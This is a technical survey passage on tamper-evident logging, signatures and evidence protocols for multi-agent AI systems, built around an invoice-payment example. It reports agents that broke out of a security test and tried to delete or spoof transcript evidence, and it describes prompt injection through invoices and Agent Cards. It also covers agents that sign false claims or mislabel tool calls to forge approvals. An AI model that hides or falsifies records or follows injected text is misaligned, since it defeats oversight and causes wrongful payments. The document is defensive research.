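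Readers can detect the split by comparing heads. If D and the auditor hold different signed heads for the same number of records, the two signatures prove that the log's operator cheated. If one head covers more records, either reader can request a consistency proof between the two, which the operator can't produce if the log has split. Agents could compare heads with little overhead by including the latest head they have seen in their ordinary messages. The messages must travel by a route the operator doesn't control, or the operator could replace the heads.

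Witnesses compare heads systematically. Each witness stores the last head it countersigned and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof from the old head to the new. Readers reject any head with too few countersignatures. If there are five witnesses and readers require four countersignatures, two conflicting heads need eight in total, so at least three witnesses must sign both. If readers require only three, one dishonest witness signing both heads is enough for both to reach the minimum.

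#### If the log and its witnesses collude

If enough witnesses collude with the log's operator, a split view passes every check that D can make alone, because the head and proofs are valid and the required countersignatures are present. D can detect the fraud only by comparing its head with a public anchor or with the head of a reader who has seen the other version.

If everyone who holds an old head colludes to discard it, the chain's owner can replace all the records that head covered, and no calculation will reveal the change. A verifier can still detect the change if one honest outsider has kept a copy of the old head, but only in records up to that head, and only if the verifier asks that outsider and has reason to believe the copy is genuine.

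It therefore matters who picks the witnesses. Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's own digest to select them at random from all the users of a service. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the users is dishonest and the digest selects $k$ of them, a forger needs about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ attempts to get only accomplices. When half the users are dishonest, five witnesses are far too few, because the forger would probably get five accomplices after about 32 small changes to an invoice's wording. With 80 witnesses, the forger would need about $2^{80}$ attempts. Few companies would collect 80 signatures for an invoice of 4,200 euros, so in practice it is better to choose a few witnesses with different owners and interests.

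A public ledger avoids some of this because all its readers should see the same entries. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, if a company anchors two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

### Anchored logs for agents

Four designs from 2026 apply these methods to agents or could easily do so. Only *Agent Flight Recorder* comes with measurements. It hashes records into a chain, collects them in batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. If $M_t$ is the root of batch $t$, the value it anchors is

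$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

so each anchor also covers every earlier batch, and a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

In tests with 10,000 artificial events, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the recorder had to prepare and sign an anchor. These delays are negligible next to a language model's response time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. A replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern, but those events included no approvals or handovers between agents.

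They then tampered with the log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the change to the last record in each case. It detected none of the ten forks, in which a second recorder continued the log differently from a shared beginning. With anchors, the system detected all ten forks. This result was almost certain in advance because the verifier already had the correct anchored roots to compare with each fork. It confirms that the program works, but a real verifier would first have to find those roots. The study didn't test a timestamping authority or a transparency log for comparison.

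*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes an architecture but does not evaluate it. The paper was prompted by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents had tried to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Anchors wouldn't have stopped the attack, but they could have exposed later changes to any transcripts that were already anchored. This seems the best argument for keeping anchors outside the environment where agents run.

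WARD is also only a specification, an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 4 March 2027. It comes with example chains that anyone can recompute, but no measurements. A separate WARD chain stores the identifiers and digests of agents' messages, never their content. It periodically produces a "tip", which contains the head and the number of records, and the company can publish the tip elsewhere. If a company has many chains, a further chain can record all their tips, so that one published head covers them all.

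WARD must never delay the agents it observes, so if witnessing fails, the payment goes ahead and the failure appears only in a log. That keeps the business running, but it is the wrong choice for a large payment. The signature on a tip covers only the head, so someone could change the tip's creation date without invalidating the signature. A verifier should therefore take the date from the place where the tip was published.

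*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the most mature specification. Unlike the WARD draft, it has the consensus of the IETF, which published it in June as RFC 9943, a standards-track document. The RFC contains no performance tests. SCITT was designed for software supply chains, in which companies make claims about the origin and safety of programs, but it can handle other kinds of statement.

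For C's approval, SCITT would work as follows:

1. C signs a statement that it approved the invoice.
2. C sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against a published policy and adds it to a log.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
4. C attaches the receipt and sends both to D, which checks the signature and the receipt before paying.

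The statement can be encrypted. C can also register it with several services, so that D doesn't have to depend on just one. Birkholz and colleagues require receipts to support inclusion proofs but leave consistency proofs optional, so a receipt on its own doesn't rule out a split view. Before relying on a service, D's operator should find out whether it offers consistency proofs and whether any independent party asks for them.

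## Signatures and the question of who sent what

Neither a digest nor an anchor shows who wrote a record. An intruder could write an approval under C's name into the company's log before the company anchors the head. To tie the approval to C, a verifier needs a digital signature made with a key that only C's operator controls.

If each message is signed separately, someone can delete one without invalidating the signatures on the others. Suppose B warns that the order was for only 2,400 euros, and C approves the invoice anyway. Someone who wants to hide the warning can delete B's message. The signatures on A's and C's messages remain valid because neither covers anything B wrote, so D sees an invoice that A read and C approved.

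To close the gap, each agent signs a digest that covers both its own record and the previous digest:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_i}(h_i)$$

Here $sk_i$ is the private key of the agent that wrote record $i$. If someone deletes B's record, the previous digest in C's record no longer matches the record that now comes before it. A forger could recompute C's digest, as in an unsigned chain, but couldn't produce C's signature on the new value. A forger can still easily remove records from the end of the chain, because no later signature covers them.

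Signatures distinguish agents only if each agent has its own key. Dalugoda's *HDP* (2026) is a protocol for recording which person authorised a task and how agents passed it on. Each new signature covers the original authorisation and every earlier handover. But in version 0.1, all the signatures use the key of the party that issued the authorisation. A verifier can detect an altered handover but can't tell from the signatures which agent made each handover.

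### A signed trace of the whole task

Laws and colleagues, who showed how one malicious agent can derail a task that several companies share, also designed a defence. Their Verified Execution Trace is a signed chain that starts with the user. In the invoice example, an accounts clerk might sign a request to process the invoice by noon on Friday, using only agents A, B, C and D. Each agent then writes a message with ten fields:

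- the task's identifier
- the time
- the step number
- the deadline
- the sender
- the receiver
- the result of this step
- the remaining work
- the agents allowed to take part
- the digest of the previous message

The agent signs the digest of these fields, adds its message to the earlier ones and sends the whole trace to the next agent. The receiver field makes it harder to hide a step, because A's signed message shows that A handed the task to B. If C's message came straight after A's, its sender wouldn't match the receiver named in A's message.

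Before doing any work, the receiving agent makes several checks:

1. It checks the signatures. Under sender verification, it checks only the message it has just received. Under full-trace verification, it checks every signature and every link back to the user.
2. It confirms that the message came from the right agent, was meant for itself, and that the user allowed both of them to take part.
3. It checks the user's signature on the first message, and compares the task identifier, deadline and list of agents with the ones the user set.
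4. It confirms that the deadline hasn't passed, the message's time is plausible and the step number is right.
5. It looks up the task and step number in its own list of accepted messages, and rejects the message if it has accepted that step before.

With sender verification, D could pay after checking only C's signature, even if someone had altered A's record two steps earlier. Laws and colleagues found that both methods took negligible time compared with the language models. They recommend full-trace verification as the default, and there seems to be little reason to use anything weaker for payments.

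In their experiments, full-trace verification caught every attempt to rewrite the user's task or edit the list of completed work. An agent that follows the protocol but signs a wrong answer still passes all these checks. To catch such cases, they add an auditor that uses a language model to look for suspicious behaviour.

#### The integrity theorem

The protocol's main theorem states that no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of producing an integrity violation. An integrity violation is a trace that the auditor accepts even though it contains either a message with an honest agent's valid signature that the agent never produced, or an honest agent's message placed after a different message from the one the agent was responding to.

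The proof takes each possibility in turn, here with C as the honest agent.

1. Suppose the trace contains a message that C never wrote, with a valid signature under C's key. Either the attacker forged the signature, or C once signed a different message with the same digest, which is a collision.
2. Suppose C's message is real but someone has replaced B's. C's message contains the digest of B's original. The auditor accepts the trace only if the replacement has the same digest, which is again a collision.

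The theorem doesn't restrict what B writes in its own message. But once an honest C has signed a message that follows B's, B can't replace its message without breaking the link.

### Contradictory messages and broken links

A dishonest C could send D an approval and send the company's auditor a refusal, both as step 3 of the same task. Laws and colleagues prove that two different, validly signed messages with the same task identifier, step number and sender show that the sender is malicious, unless someone has forged a signature or found a hash collision. An honest agent never accepts the same step twice, so it signs only one message in reply.

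This reasoning depends on the agent's list of accepted messages. If C's server crashed and restarted from an old backup, an honest C might process the same request again, give a different answer and look guilty. A thief with C's key could also frame C. An operator should therefore make sure the list survives a restart and investigate a contradiction before accusing anyone.

The auditor also has to obtain both messages. It can ask all the agents on the user's list for the traces they have seen, and if the second version reached any honest agent, that agent will provide it. The protocol can't stop C from sending two versions, so D may already have paid by the time the auditor compares them.

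A broken link is harder to attribute. If C rejects a message from B because the signature doesn't verify, the auditor can't tell whether B sent a bad message or C is falsely accusing B. Laws and colleagues point out that settling this would take a trusted third party that watches every exchange. Their auditor lists both agents as suspects. After a missed deadline, it likewise suspects both the last sender and the intended receiver in the longest valid trace. If an agent has signed something that breaks the rules, such as an altered deadline, the auditor blames that agent alone.

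Laws and colleagues expect reputations to reveal over time which agents are at fault, since an honest agent will have many trouble-free exchanges with others. This could work in a large network where agents often change partners. In the invoice example, A hands its work only to B, so no one could tell from repeated failures between them whether the bookkeeping firm or the company was at fault.

The theorems also assume that the user is honest, the auditor is trustworthy, each public key belongs to the right agent, messages between honest agents always arrive, clocks roughly agree, and malicious agents don't collude. These are strong assumptions, and the last is doubtful when money is involved. If B and C collude and no honest agent has received the old version, B can replace its warning with a clean match, C can sign a new approval, and every signature and link will be valid.

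### When someone steals a signing key

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied what a signed chain can still prove after a thief obtains one of the keys. They use "deployer" for the operator that hosts an agent and controls its signing key. When one agent delegates work to another, as C does to D, the first is the parent and the second is the child.

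They first compared six designs on the assumption that all the keys are safe. The table shows whether each attack succeeds.

| Attack | No links | Unsigned digests | Separate signatures | Signed chain, Merkle variant or co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false record | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Remove a middle record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move a record to another chain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
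| Revise an earlier record | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Give a parent too many children | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the verifier enforces a signed limit |

Unsigned digests stop none of these attacks, because an attacker who changes an earlier record can recompute the later digests. Signing each record separately does not detect B's missing warning, because each remaining record still verifies on its own.

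The signed chain, the Merkle variant and the co-signed graph perform equally well here. The Merkle variant replaces the previous digest in each record of a signed chain with a Merkle root that covers all the earlier records. Short inclusion proofs are no advantage, because Liu and Yu's verifier checks the whole path.

The differences appear when a thief steals the child's key. Suppose the thief has the payment provider's key and can read C's genuine approval. The thief computes the digest of that approval and signs a new record in which D pays 42,000 euros as a result. The signed chain and the Merkle variant both accept this record, although the company never agreed to the handover, because they require only the child's signature.

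In the co-signed graph, the parent and the child must both sign any handover between deployers. The text they sign includes the digest of the parent's record and all the child's fields, among them the digest of its output. A thief with only one of the two keys can't produce both signatures, so the verifier rejects the new record. Liu and Yu prove that getting past this check would require forging a signature or finding a hash collision. A thief with both keys can still invent a handover.

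Laws and colleagues' protocol gives part of this protection without a second signature on the handover, because C's message already identifies D as the receiver and describes the remaining work. A thief with D's key couldn't attach D's record to a message that C had addressed to another agent. The thief could still report a false result for a task that C had given to D.

Co-signing requires the parent to be online to sign each handover. If it refuses or doesn't answer in time, the handover fails. Liu and Yu suggest using an ordinary signed chain between agents of the same deployer and reserving the second signature for handovers between deployers. This seems to suit the invoice agents, where only the handovers from A to B and from C to D are between companies.

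None of the designs stops a deployer from rewriting its own records at the end of a chain. The company runs both B and C, so anyone with its key can replace their records and sign the new ones. This remains possible until D signs a record that includes C's digest or an outsider has a copy of the head.

#### What the checks cost

On a laptop, checking the links of a chain five records deep took an average of 24.3 microseconds for the signed chain, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These times exclude checking each record's main signature and output.

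Liu and Yu also timed a complete task. One agent found a second through its published description, the second agent called a tool, and a language model on the same computer wrote the answer. Over 30 tasks for each setup, the average time was 771 milliseconds without evidence, 826 with the signed chain and 813 with the co-signed graph. The co-signed graph does more work than the signed chain, so its lower average probably reflects chance variation in the speed of the language model, which took 681 of the 813 milliseconds.

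In a third test, on Amazon servers in three separate zones, creating the co-signed evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and fully checking it took 5.0. These figures exclude encrypted connections and any outside service that stores the keys, both of which a real payment system would probably use.

#### What 27,000 rejected forgeries show

Liu and Yu generated 27,000 invalid presentations by inserting, removing, moving or revising records, or by giving a parent too many children. Their verifiers rejected every one. Liu and Yu describe this as a test of the implementation. If the signatures and hash function are secure, a correct program has to reject these presentations, so an accepted one would have revealed a missing or faulty check.

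The test provides no evidence about the security of the cryptography, because none of the attacks tried to break SHA-256 or Ed25519, the signature method. An attack that needs $2^{128}$ trials wouldn't succeed in 27,000 anyway. The list of attacks was also fixed in advance, so the perfect score doesn't show how the program would handle an attack nobody had thought of. The result is more credible because the experiment stopped if the verifier crashed unexpectedly, so a crash couldn't be counted as a correct rejection.

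### What a valid signature identifies

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a private key signed particular bytes. A registry matches public keys to names. If the registry lists an attacker's public key under a bookkeeping firm's name, the attacker's signatures will verify as the firm's.

Liu and Yu therefore assume that someone vets deployers before adding them to the registry. They state that their design doesn't protect an open system where attackers can register themselves. Three companies that already do business together can avoid much of this problem by exchanging public keys when they sign their contract. D's operator can then keep its own list of keys, so that a later change to a shared registry doesn't affect D.

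A signature also doesn't identify the model behind an agent. The bookkeeping firm could replace A's language model with a cheaper one and keep using the same key. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) argues that if nobody can verify that one agent's output came from its declared model, nobody can trace later outputs back to the person who started the task, even if all the later agents pass their own checks.

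A signature also doesn't identify the author of an idea. B could copy A's reading of the invoice, leave out A's signature and sign the text as its own work. B's signature would be valid, and a verifier who had never seen A's record couldn't tell that the reading came from A.

The original source is just as uncertain. A's signature covers the account number that A reported, but the PDF may be a forgery. If the supplier had signed the PDF, D could check that signature, provided it had a trustworthy copy of the supplier's public key. Even then, D would know only that someone with the supplier's private key had signed the PDF.

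### Who holds the key, and what happens when it is lost

A language model shouldn't have access to its own signing key, because a prompt injection could make it reveal the key or sign a false record. In Liu and Yu's design, the software that runs the agent holds the key and fills in the signed fields. The software signs a digest of whatever the agent releases, even after a prompt injection, so investigators have reliable evidence of what the agent sent.

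Liu and Yu's registry identifies deployers, and a field in each record identifies the individual agent. B and C would both rely on the company's key, so an outsider would have to trust the company about which of them approved the payment. If one agent's job is to check another, it would be better for each to have its own key and a different administrator.

When a company discovers that someone has stolen a key, it must revoke the key by telling verifiers to stop accepting it. Until a verifier receives this notice, it will still accept the thief's signatures. Liu and Yu's prototype lets a verifier revoke a key in its own registry, but has no system for notifying other verifiers.

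A stolen key also casts doubt on older records, because the thief can put any date in a record before signing it. Liu and Yu's verifier rejects any record whose key is on its revoked list, which would include honest records from years earlier. Signed records remain in doubt unless they were anchored before the theft. If an outsider had already received the head by then, the thief can't have written the records it covers.

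#### Valid messages sent twice

An attacker can resend a genuine approval without the key. The signature is valid both times, so D has to remember which approvals it has already used. In Laws and colleagues' protocol, agents can delete entries from their lists after the task's deadline, since they would reject a late message anyway. In *HDP*, the verifier checks an expiry time and compares the session identifier in the authorisation with its own current session.

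Liu and Yu include a nonce, a value meant to be used only once, in each record. A verifier can store the nonces it has accepted, but their prototype doesn't share them with other verifiers. If the payment provider ran two copies of D with separate lists, both might accept the same approval, and the company would pay 8,400 euros. All copies of D therefore need to share one list.

### What a signed Agent Card covers

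An agent that uses A2A can publish an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes the agent to others. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for the card, eight of them required. The required fields include the agent's name, description, skills and supported interfaces. The publisher, the login methods and a list of signatures are optional.

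A signature protects the card's contents from alteration. *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation for the agent software framework AG2, explains that someone who could alter a card might send other agents to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. In AG2, signing a card and checking the signature are both optional, so an operator has to switch on both.

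According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, to check a card the verifier puts it into canonical form under RFC 8785 and gets the public key from a web address given with the signature. A forger can sign a false card and supply the address of its own key, so the verifier must decide beforehand which signers and key addresses to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, recommends a trust policy that also covers which algorithms are permitted and what to do when someone revokes a key or card.

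A card's signature doesn't cover the messages the agent sends later, so A's signed card doesn't prove that A wrote a particular invoice record. An impostor could also show a copy of a genuine card. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft, addresses this by requiring the agent to prove that it has the private key matching its card. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a similar test for a server, and warns that passing it doesn't authorise an action or establish what an agent can do.

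Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* describes an additional check on the computer system that runs the agent. The Kagenti software lets a program serve a particular card only if it runs under the expected account, which prevents another program on the same platform from publishing a convincing copy. In audit mode, however, Kagenti logs a mismatch but still accepts the card, so that mode is suitable only while a company is introducing the system.

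None of these checks establishes whether the card is truthful. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card described a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the sentence "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A language model choosing between agents would read that sentence as part of its input even if the card had a valid signature.

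### Permission that grows along the way

D may know that a message came from C without knowing whether C had permission to request the payment. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested this in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* with four programs handling an invented medical claim. A client starts the claim, the patient's agent sets out what it authorises, the hospital's agent validates the claim, and the insurer's agent decides whether to pay.

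The sender signs each request. A separate document, protected by a MAC, carries the original authorisation from agent to agent. This separation is useful because the hospital's signature shows who sent the latest request, while the document is supposed to show what the patient's agent allowed.

The system rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions, including a false sender, altered request text, five changes to the authorisation, an extra agent in the path, and an expired document. It also detected replayed requests and authorisations. These need separate lists because every handover creates a new request with a new nonce, so an attacker could put a used authorisation into a fresh request with a valid signature. The system held the lists only in memory, so restarting the program would clear them.

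In the remaining case, Donno and colleagues added permission to approve the reimbursement to what the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The system accepted the change because it checked only that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurer. It didn't check the rule that an agent may pass on no more authority than it received:

$$\mathrm{Scope}_{i+1} \subseteq \mathrm{Scope}_i$$

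This test covered only the path check, and an outsider without the MAC key couldn't have made the same change to a complete request. But the test shows that a verifier can confirm every step of a delegation and still miss an increase in authority. For example, the company might allow C to approve payments up to 5,000 euros, and C might then authorise D to pay 50,000. Both signatures would be valid, so D's software also has to compare the amounts.

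The full set of protections took a median of 5.1 milliseconds and increased the message size from 513 to 3,870 bytes. Donno and colleagues repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected them every time. They caution that these repetitions can't be used to estimate how often the system would detect other attacks.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had the shared MAC key. The agent raised the authorised amount from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the digest and the MAC, and signed a new request with its own key. The request passed every check, including the insurer's. The MAC showed only that someone with the shared key had made the document, so the insurer couldn't tell that the patient's agent had authorised just 120 euros.

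If the patient's agent had signed the original authorisation, and later agents had to forward it with that signature, the insurer could have compared the two amounts. Donno and colleagues also mention macaroons, digital credentials that let each holder add restrictions before passing them on. With a well-designed macaroon, C could lower the payment limit for D but couldn't raise it.

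## Valid chains that carry false or incomplete information

A chain can pass every check on digests, signatures and permissions and still lead agent D to pay the wrong amount or the wrong account. Agent A might misread an invoice for 4,200 euros as 42,000, follow instructions hidden in the invoice and report a thief's bank account, or claim that it looked the supplier up in the company register when it never did.

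Each of these errors needs a different check. Anyone who has the PDF can reread the amount, and a digest of the PDF in A's record would confirm that it is the same file. Rereading is less reliable against hidden text, because a second language model might follow it too. A better check is to compare the account number with the one the company already has on file for that supplier. To check the register lookup, D needs evidence from the register itself or from the program that ran the lookup.

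A chain can also mislead when all its records are true. C may have received a fraud warning about the supplier and never recorded it. Or C may have approved the invoice on Monday, then withdrawn its approval on Wednesday. If D sees only Monday's record on Thursday, its information is outdated, although nobody has altered anything.

### Evidence that the agent can't write

PCM deals mainly with false claims about what an agent has done. Ghosh assumes that an attacker may fully control the sending agent, so the agent holds no signing key and can't write to the log. Before each tool call, the agent must ask a signer, a separate service that decides whether to allow the call and, if necessary, asks a named person. Another program, the executor, can then run the call and report the result directly to the signer. The agent may instead run the call itself, but the signer marks that result as the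 agent's own report.

A message with evidence then takes four steps:

1. The agent writes the message and lists its claims, for example that Alice approved a refund.
2. It gets the log records that support each claim from the signer, along with proofs that they are in the log, and attaches them.
3. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the proofs, compares the records with the claims, and gives each claim a verdict. It doesn't have to contact the sender or the signer.

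There are three possible verdicts on a claim:

- Proven: the evidence verifies, and it includes a record from someone other than the agent that matches the claim.
- Unproven: the claim has no evidence, or only the agent's own report, or the verifier can't tell whether a record matches.
- Failed: the claim is malformed, the evidence doesn't verify, or no record in it supports the claim.

The receiver rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the result is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven part as only the sender's word. The current version of PCM can prove only four types of claim.

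| Claim | What proves it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A test suite passed | An executor ran exactly that command and it succeeded | The agent ran the tests itself |
| A person approved something | The approval, the request that the person answered, and the record of the tool call it concerned | The approval alone |
| The agent reached a web host | A network monitor saw a connection, or an executor fetched a page successfully | An attempt to connect |
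| The agent wrote a file | An executor wrote that exact content to that exact path | A write to a path that may or may not be the same file |

The rule for approvals came from a flaw in an early draft. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so an agent could ask to read a file and call that request "refund-81-approved". Once a person had approved reading the file, the agent could prove that the person had approved "refund-81-approved". PCM now traces the approval back to the actual tool call. A sender can also ask the verifier to check that the approval covers the present request, so that an approval for $5 can't support a request for $50.

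For the invoice agents, PCM could prove that a named person approved the payment. None of the four types covers the invoice amount, so the receiver would still have only A's word that it is 4,200 euros. Even a proven claim can mean less than it seems to, because some test programs report success when configured to run no tests. The receiver must therefore also decide which test commands it accepts.

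### A benchmark of 712 false messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. The false messages included invented events, failures reported as successes, altered or borrowed evidence, replayed messages and excessive permissions. Ghosh produced the messages by running real test suites, fetching pages from a local web server and writing files, then labelled each one according to what had happened, so the labels didn't depend on any verifier's verdict.

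PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as accept-unproven and fully accepted 10. All ten relied on outdated evidence. In five, a test suite had passed and then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and the sender cited the first version.

The figure of 10 holds only if the receiver doesn't act on unproven claims. If D paid whenever a message wasn't rejected, it would act on 86 of the 712 false messages, or 12 per cent. But D can't assume that unproven messages are lies, because when Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 became accept-unproven. To protect against false claims, a payment system therefore has to refuse some honest requests or ask for the missing evidence.

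Of 83 complete, honest messages, PCM fully accepted 69 and marked 12 as accept-unproven because their senders hadn't asked the verifier to check that an approval covered the request. It rejected the other two, even though the agent truthfully claimed to have reached a web host. The host had answered that the page didn't exist, and the executor had recorded this as a failure.

Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and PCM missed two of them. It accepted some false messages, when the target was none, and it proved 76 of 78 honest claims that had outside evidence (about 97 per cent), when the target was at least 99 per cent. PCM met the other two targets. It proved no claim that rested only on the agent's own report, and two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

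#### The comparison with other protocols

Ghosh also checked the same false messages with plain A2A and with models of six deployed protocols.

| What the receiver uses | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 |
| uAgents, which signs each message | 702 |
| Signed web requests with a replay check (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | 550 |
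| Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's protocol for purchases by agents | 509 |
| AP2, another protocol for payments by agents | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The numbers for signed messages are high because a lying agent can sign its own lie. Signatures help only against forgeries and some replays. SCITT receipts caught 162 false messages because the attached records weren't in the log. But SCITT has no rule that connects a record to a claim, so a sender could cite a genuine record as support for something it didn't show.

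The comparison is less fair to the payment protocols. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are meant to show whether someone authorised a purchase, but 450 of the false messages concerned tests, web hosts or files, which neither protocol is meant to check. Ghosh built the six models from the protocols' specifications and didn't run their software. The benchmark also lacked some values that the payment models needed, so they rejected more messages than they otherwise would have. Ghosh's best estimate for a faithful version is 553 for AP2 and 559 for Verifiable Intent.

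#### How far to trust the result

Ghosh created the protocol, the benchmark and both PCM verifiers. This doesn't make the result wrong, and Ghosh deserves credit for reporting two missed targets. But the benchmark contains the lies that PCM's designer thought of. Ghosh's 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of lies accepted, 0.8 to 2.6 per cent, doesn't account for kinds of lies that the benchmark leaves out.

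Ghosh had also run PCM on most of the benchmark before. In that earlier run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them for reasons other than outdated evidence. Ghosh fixed those problems, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again. This is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but the final score is probably better than PCM would achieve on attacks written by someone else. An independent team could check this fairly easily, because the code and the benchmark are public.

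All the results assume an honest signer. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records, because PCM uses one key for all three. Outside witnesses can expose forged log records but not forged messages or permissions. However, the verifier repeats some of the signer's work. Ghosh imitated a faulty signer by having 11 permissions signed in violation of the rules, and the verifier rejected all of them.

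In the invoice example, the company would probably run the signer for B and C. PCM would then protect D if hidden text took control of C, because C couldn't write the evidence itself. It wouldn't protect D from a dishonest company. For that, D would need evidence from a signer or executor that the company doesn't control.

The protection adds little overhead. A message with one claim has a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, depending on the type of claim, and a receiver can check a typical message in about a millisecond. After a tool call, the sender may have to wait about a second to get proof of the call from the log.

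### When true evidence is out of date

The sender chooses which records to attach, so it can show that something happened, but not that nothing has happened since. This is how C's withdrawn approval could still lead to a payment, and why PCM wrongly accepted the ten messages. Permissions have the same problem because PCM can't revoke them. A permission that a person regrets after five minutes remains valid until it expires, which can take up to 24 hours.

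Ghosh recommends three checks for a receiver that needs current information:

- Refuse evidence above a certain age. The receiver should go by the oldest attached record, because a sender can always add newer ones.
- Refuse evidence from before the last known change. If the supplier's bank details changed on Tuesday, D shouldn't accept an approval from Monday.
- Compare digests. If D has the invoice file, it can hash the file and confirm that C approved this exact version.

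Only the digest comparison rules out a later change, and it works only for files that the receiver has. An age limit just shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed. With a one-hour limit, D would still pay if C withdrew its approval after ten minutes.

A planned version of PCM would use the links in a hash chain to prevent a sender from leaving out a withdrawal. The signer would name the sender's latest log record in each message, and the sender would have to attach every record from the cited one up to that latest one. Each record after the cited one would add about one kilobyte. The method would still miss anything in another agent's records, such as a decision by the company's fraud team to block the supplier.

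Just before a large payment, it may be simpler for D to ask the company directly whether the approval still stands. D gets a current answer, but the company's system has to be online at that moment.

### An auditor that reads the whole trace

A person who read all four invoice records might notice that A reported 42,000 euros when the order was for 4,200. Laws and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the same. Their auditor first checks the signatures and links of a completed trace. It then gives a language model a plain summary of each step, with the task the agent received, the part it did itself, its result and the work it passed on. The model also receives the number of steps and the total time.

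In the experiment, four agents worked on problems that none could solve alone, because each had only part of the information. In each run, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The 13 types of attack were meant to cause wrong answers, waste time and computing power, or extract private information from other agents. Each attack was tried five times on each of 20 problems.

Averaged over the 13 attacks, recall was 98 per cent, so the malicious agent was almost always among those the auditor blamed. Precision was lower, at 83 per cent, mainly because the cryptographic checks blame both the sender and the receiver. Those checks caught four of the attacks while the agents were still working, and precision for those four was 50 per cent. For the other nine, the language model always blamed one agent and was right about 97 per cent of the time.

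The auditor did worst when an agent passed a false intermediate result to the next one, which is the attack most similar to a false invoice amount. It identified the culprit in 83 per cent of those cases, or 88 per cent when its instructions described the possible attacks. The score was probably lower because a false result can look ordinary unless something else in the trace contradicts it. If A reported the wrong bank account and no other agent had the right one, the auditor would have nothing to compare it with.

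#### Accusing an innocent agent

The auditor was told that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none seemed obviously malicious. On a trace with no attacker, an auditor that followed these instructions would accuse an innocent agent every time. Laws and colleagues report no test on such traces, so the experiment doesn't show how often the auditor would falsely accuse an agent if it could answer that none was malicious.

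They argue that users would call the auditor only when they suspected a problem, such as a wrong answer. But honest agents also make mistakes. Without an attacker, the stronger of the two models in the study solved 91 per cent of the problems and the weaker one 38 per cent. If an attacker spoils 10 of 1,000 tasks and the stronger model gets 9 per cent of the others wrong, a user who audits every wrong answer would examine about 99 traces. In 89 of them, the auditor would accuse an innocent agent.

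The 98 per cent figure therefore measures how well the auditor picks the culprit when there is one, not how well it can tell an attack from an honest mistake. A company would first want to know which of the two caused a wrong payment. The attacks also didn't include messages addressed to the auditor. Since the auditor reads text that the agents wrote, an attacker could try to influence it by prompt injection. The auditor's answer is a useful place for an investigator to start, but a company shouldn't end a contract because of it.

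### Events that nobody recorded

An auditor can't read a record that doesn't exist. Imagine that C receives a fraud warning, ignores it and records only its approval. Now imagine that no warning arrives, and C records the same approval at the same moment. The two chains consist of exactly the same bytes. If $R(E)$ is the chain that results from the events $E$, and $V$ is any method of checking a chain, then

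$$R(E) = R(E') \;\Rightarrow\; V(R(E)) = V(R(E'))$$

Checking the chain alone can't distinguish the two cases. A stronger hash function, more signatures or more anchors wouldn't help, because they only protect records after somebody has written them.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small program that runs inside an agent and writes the agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals to a hash chain. The article warns that an unaltered chain may still lack records, and it recommends an outside witness as the remedy. But a witness can only expose the deletion of records it has already counted. It can't detect an event that the program never recorded, perhaps because the program had crashed or the agent used a connection that the program didn't monitor.

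#### A recorder outside the agent

A recorder inside an agent is easy to install, but an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to switch the recorder off. Putting the recorder between the agent and everything the agent can affect is safer. The company could keep the passwords for its supplier database and bank in a separate gateway, so that C would have to send each request through it. The gateway would record each request before passing it on and refuse any request it couldn't record.

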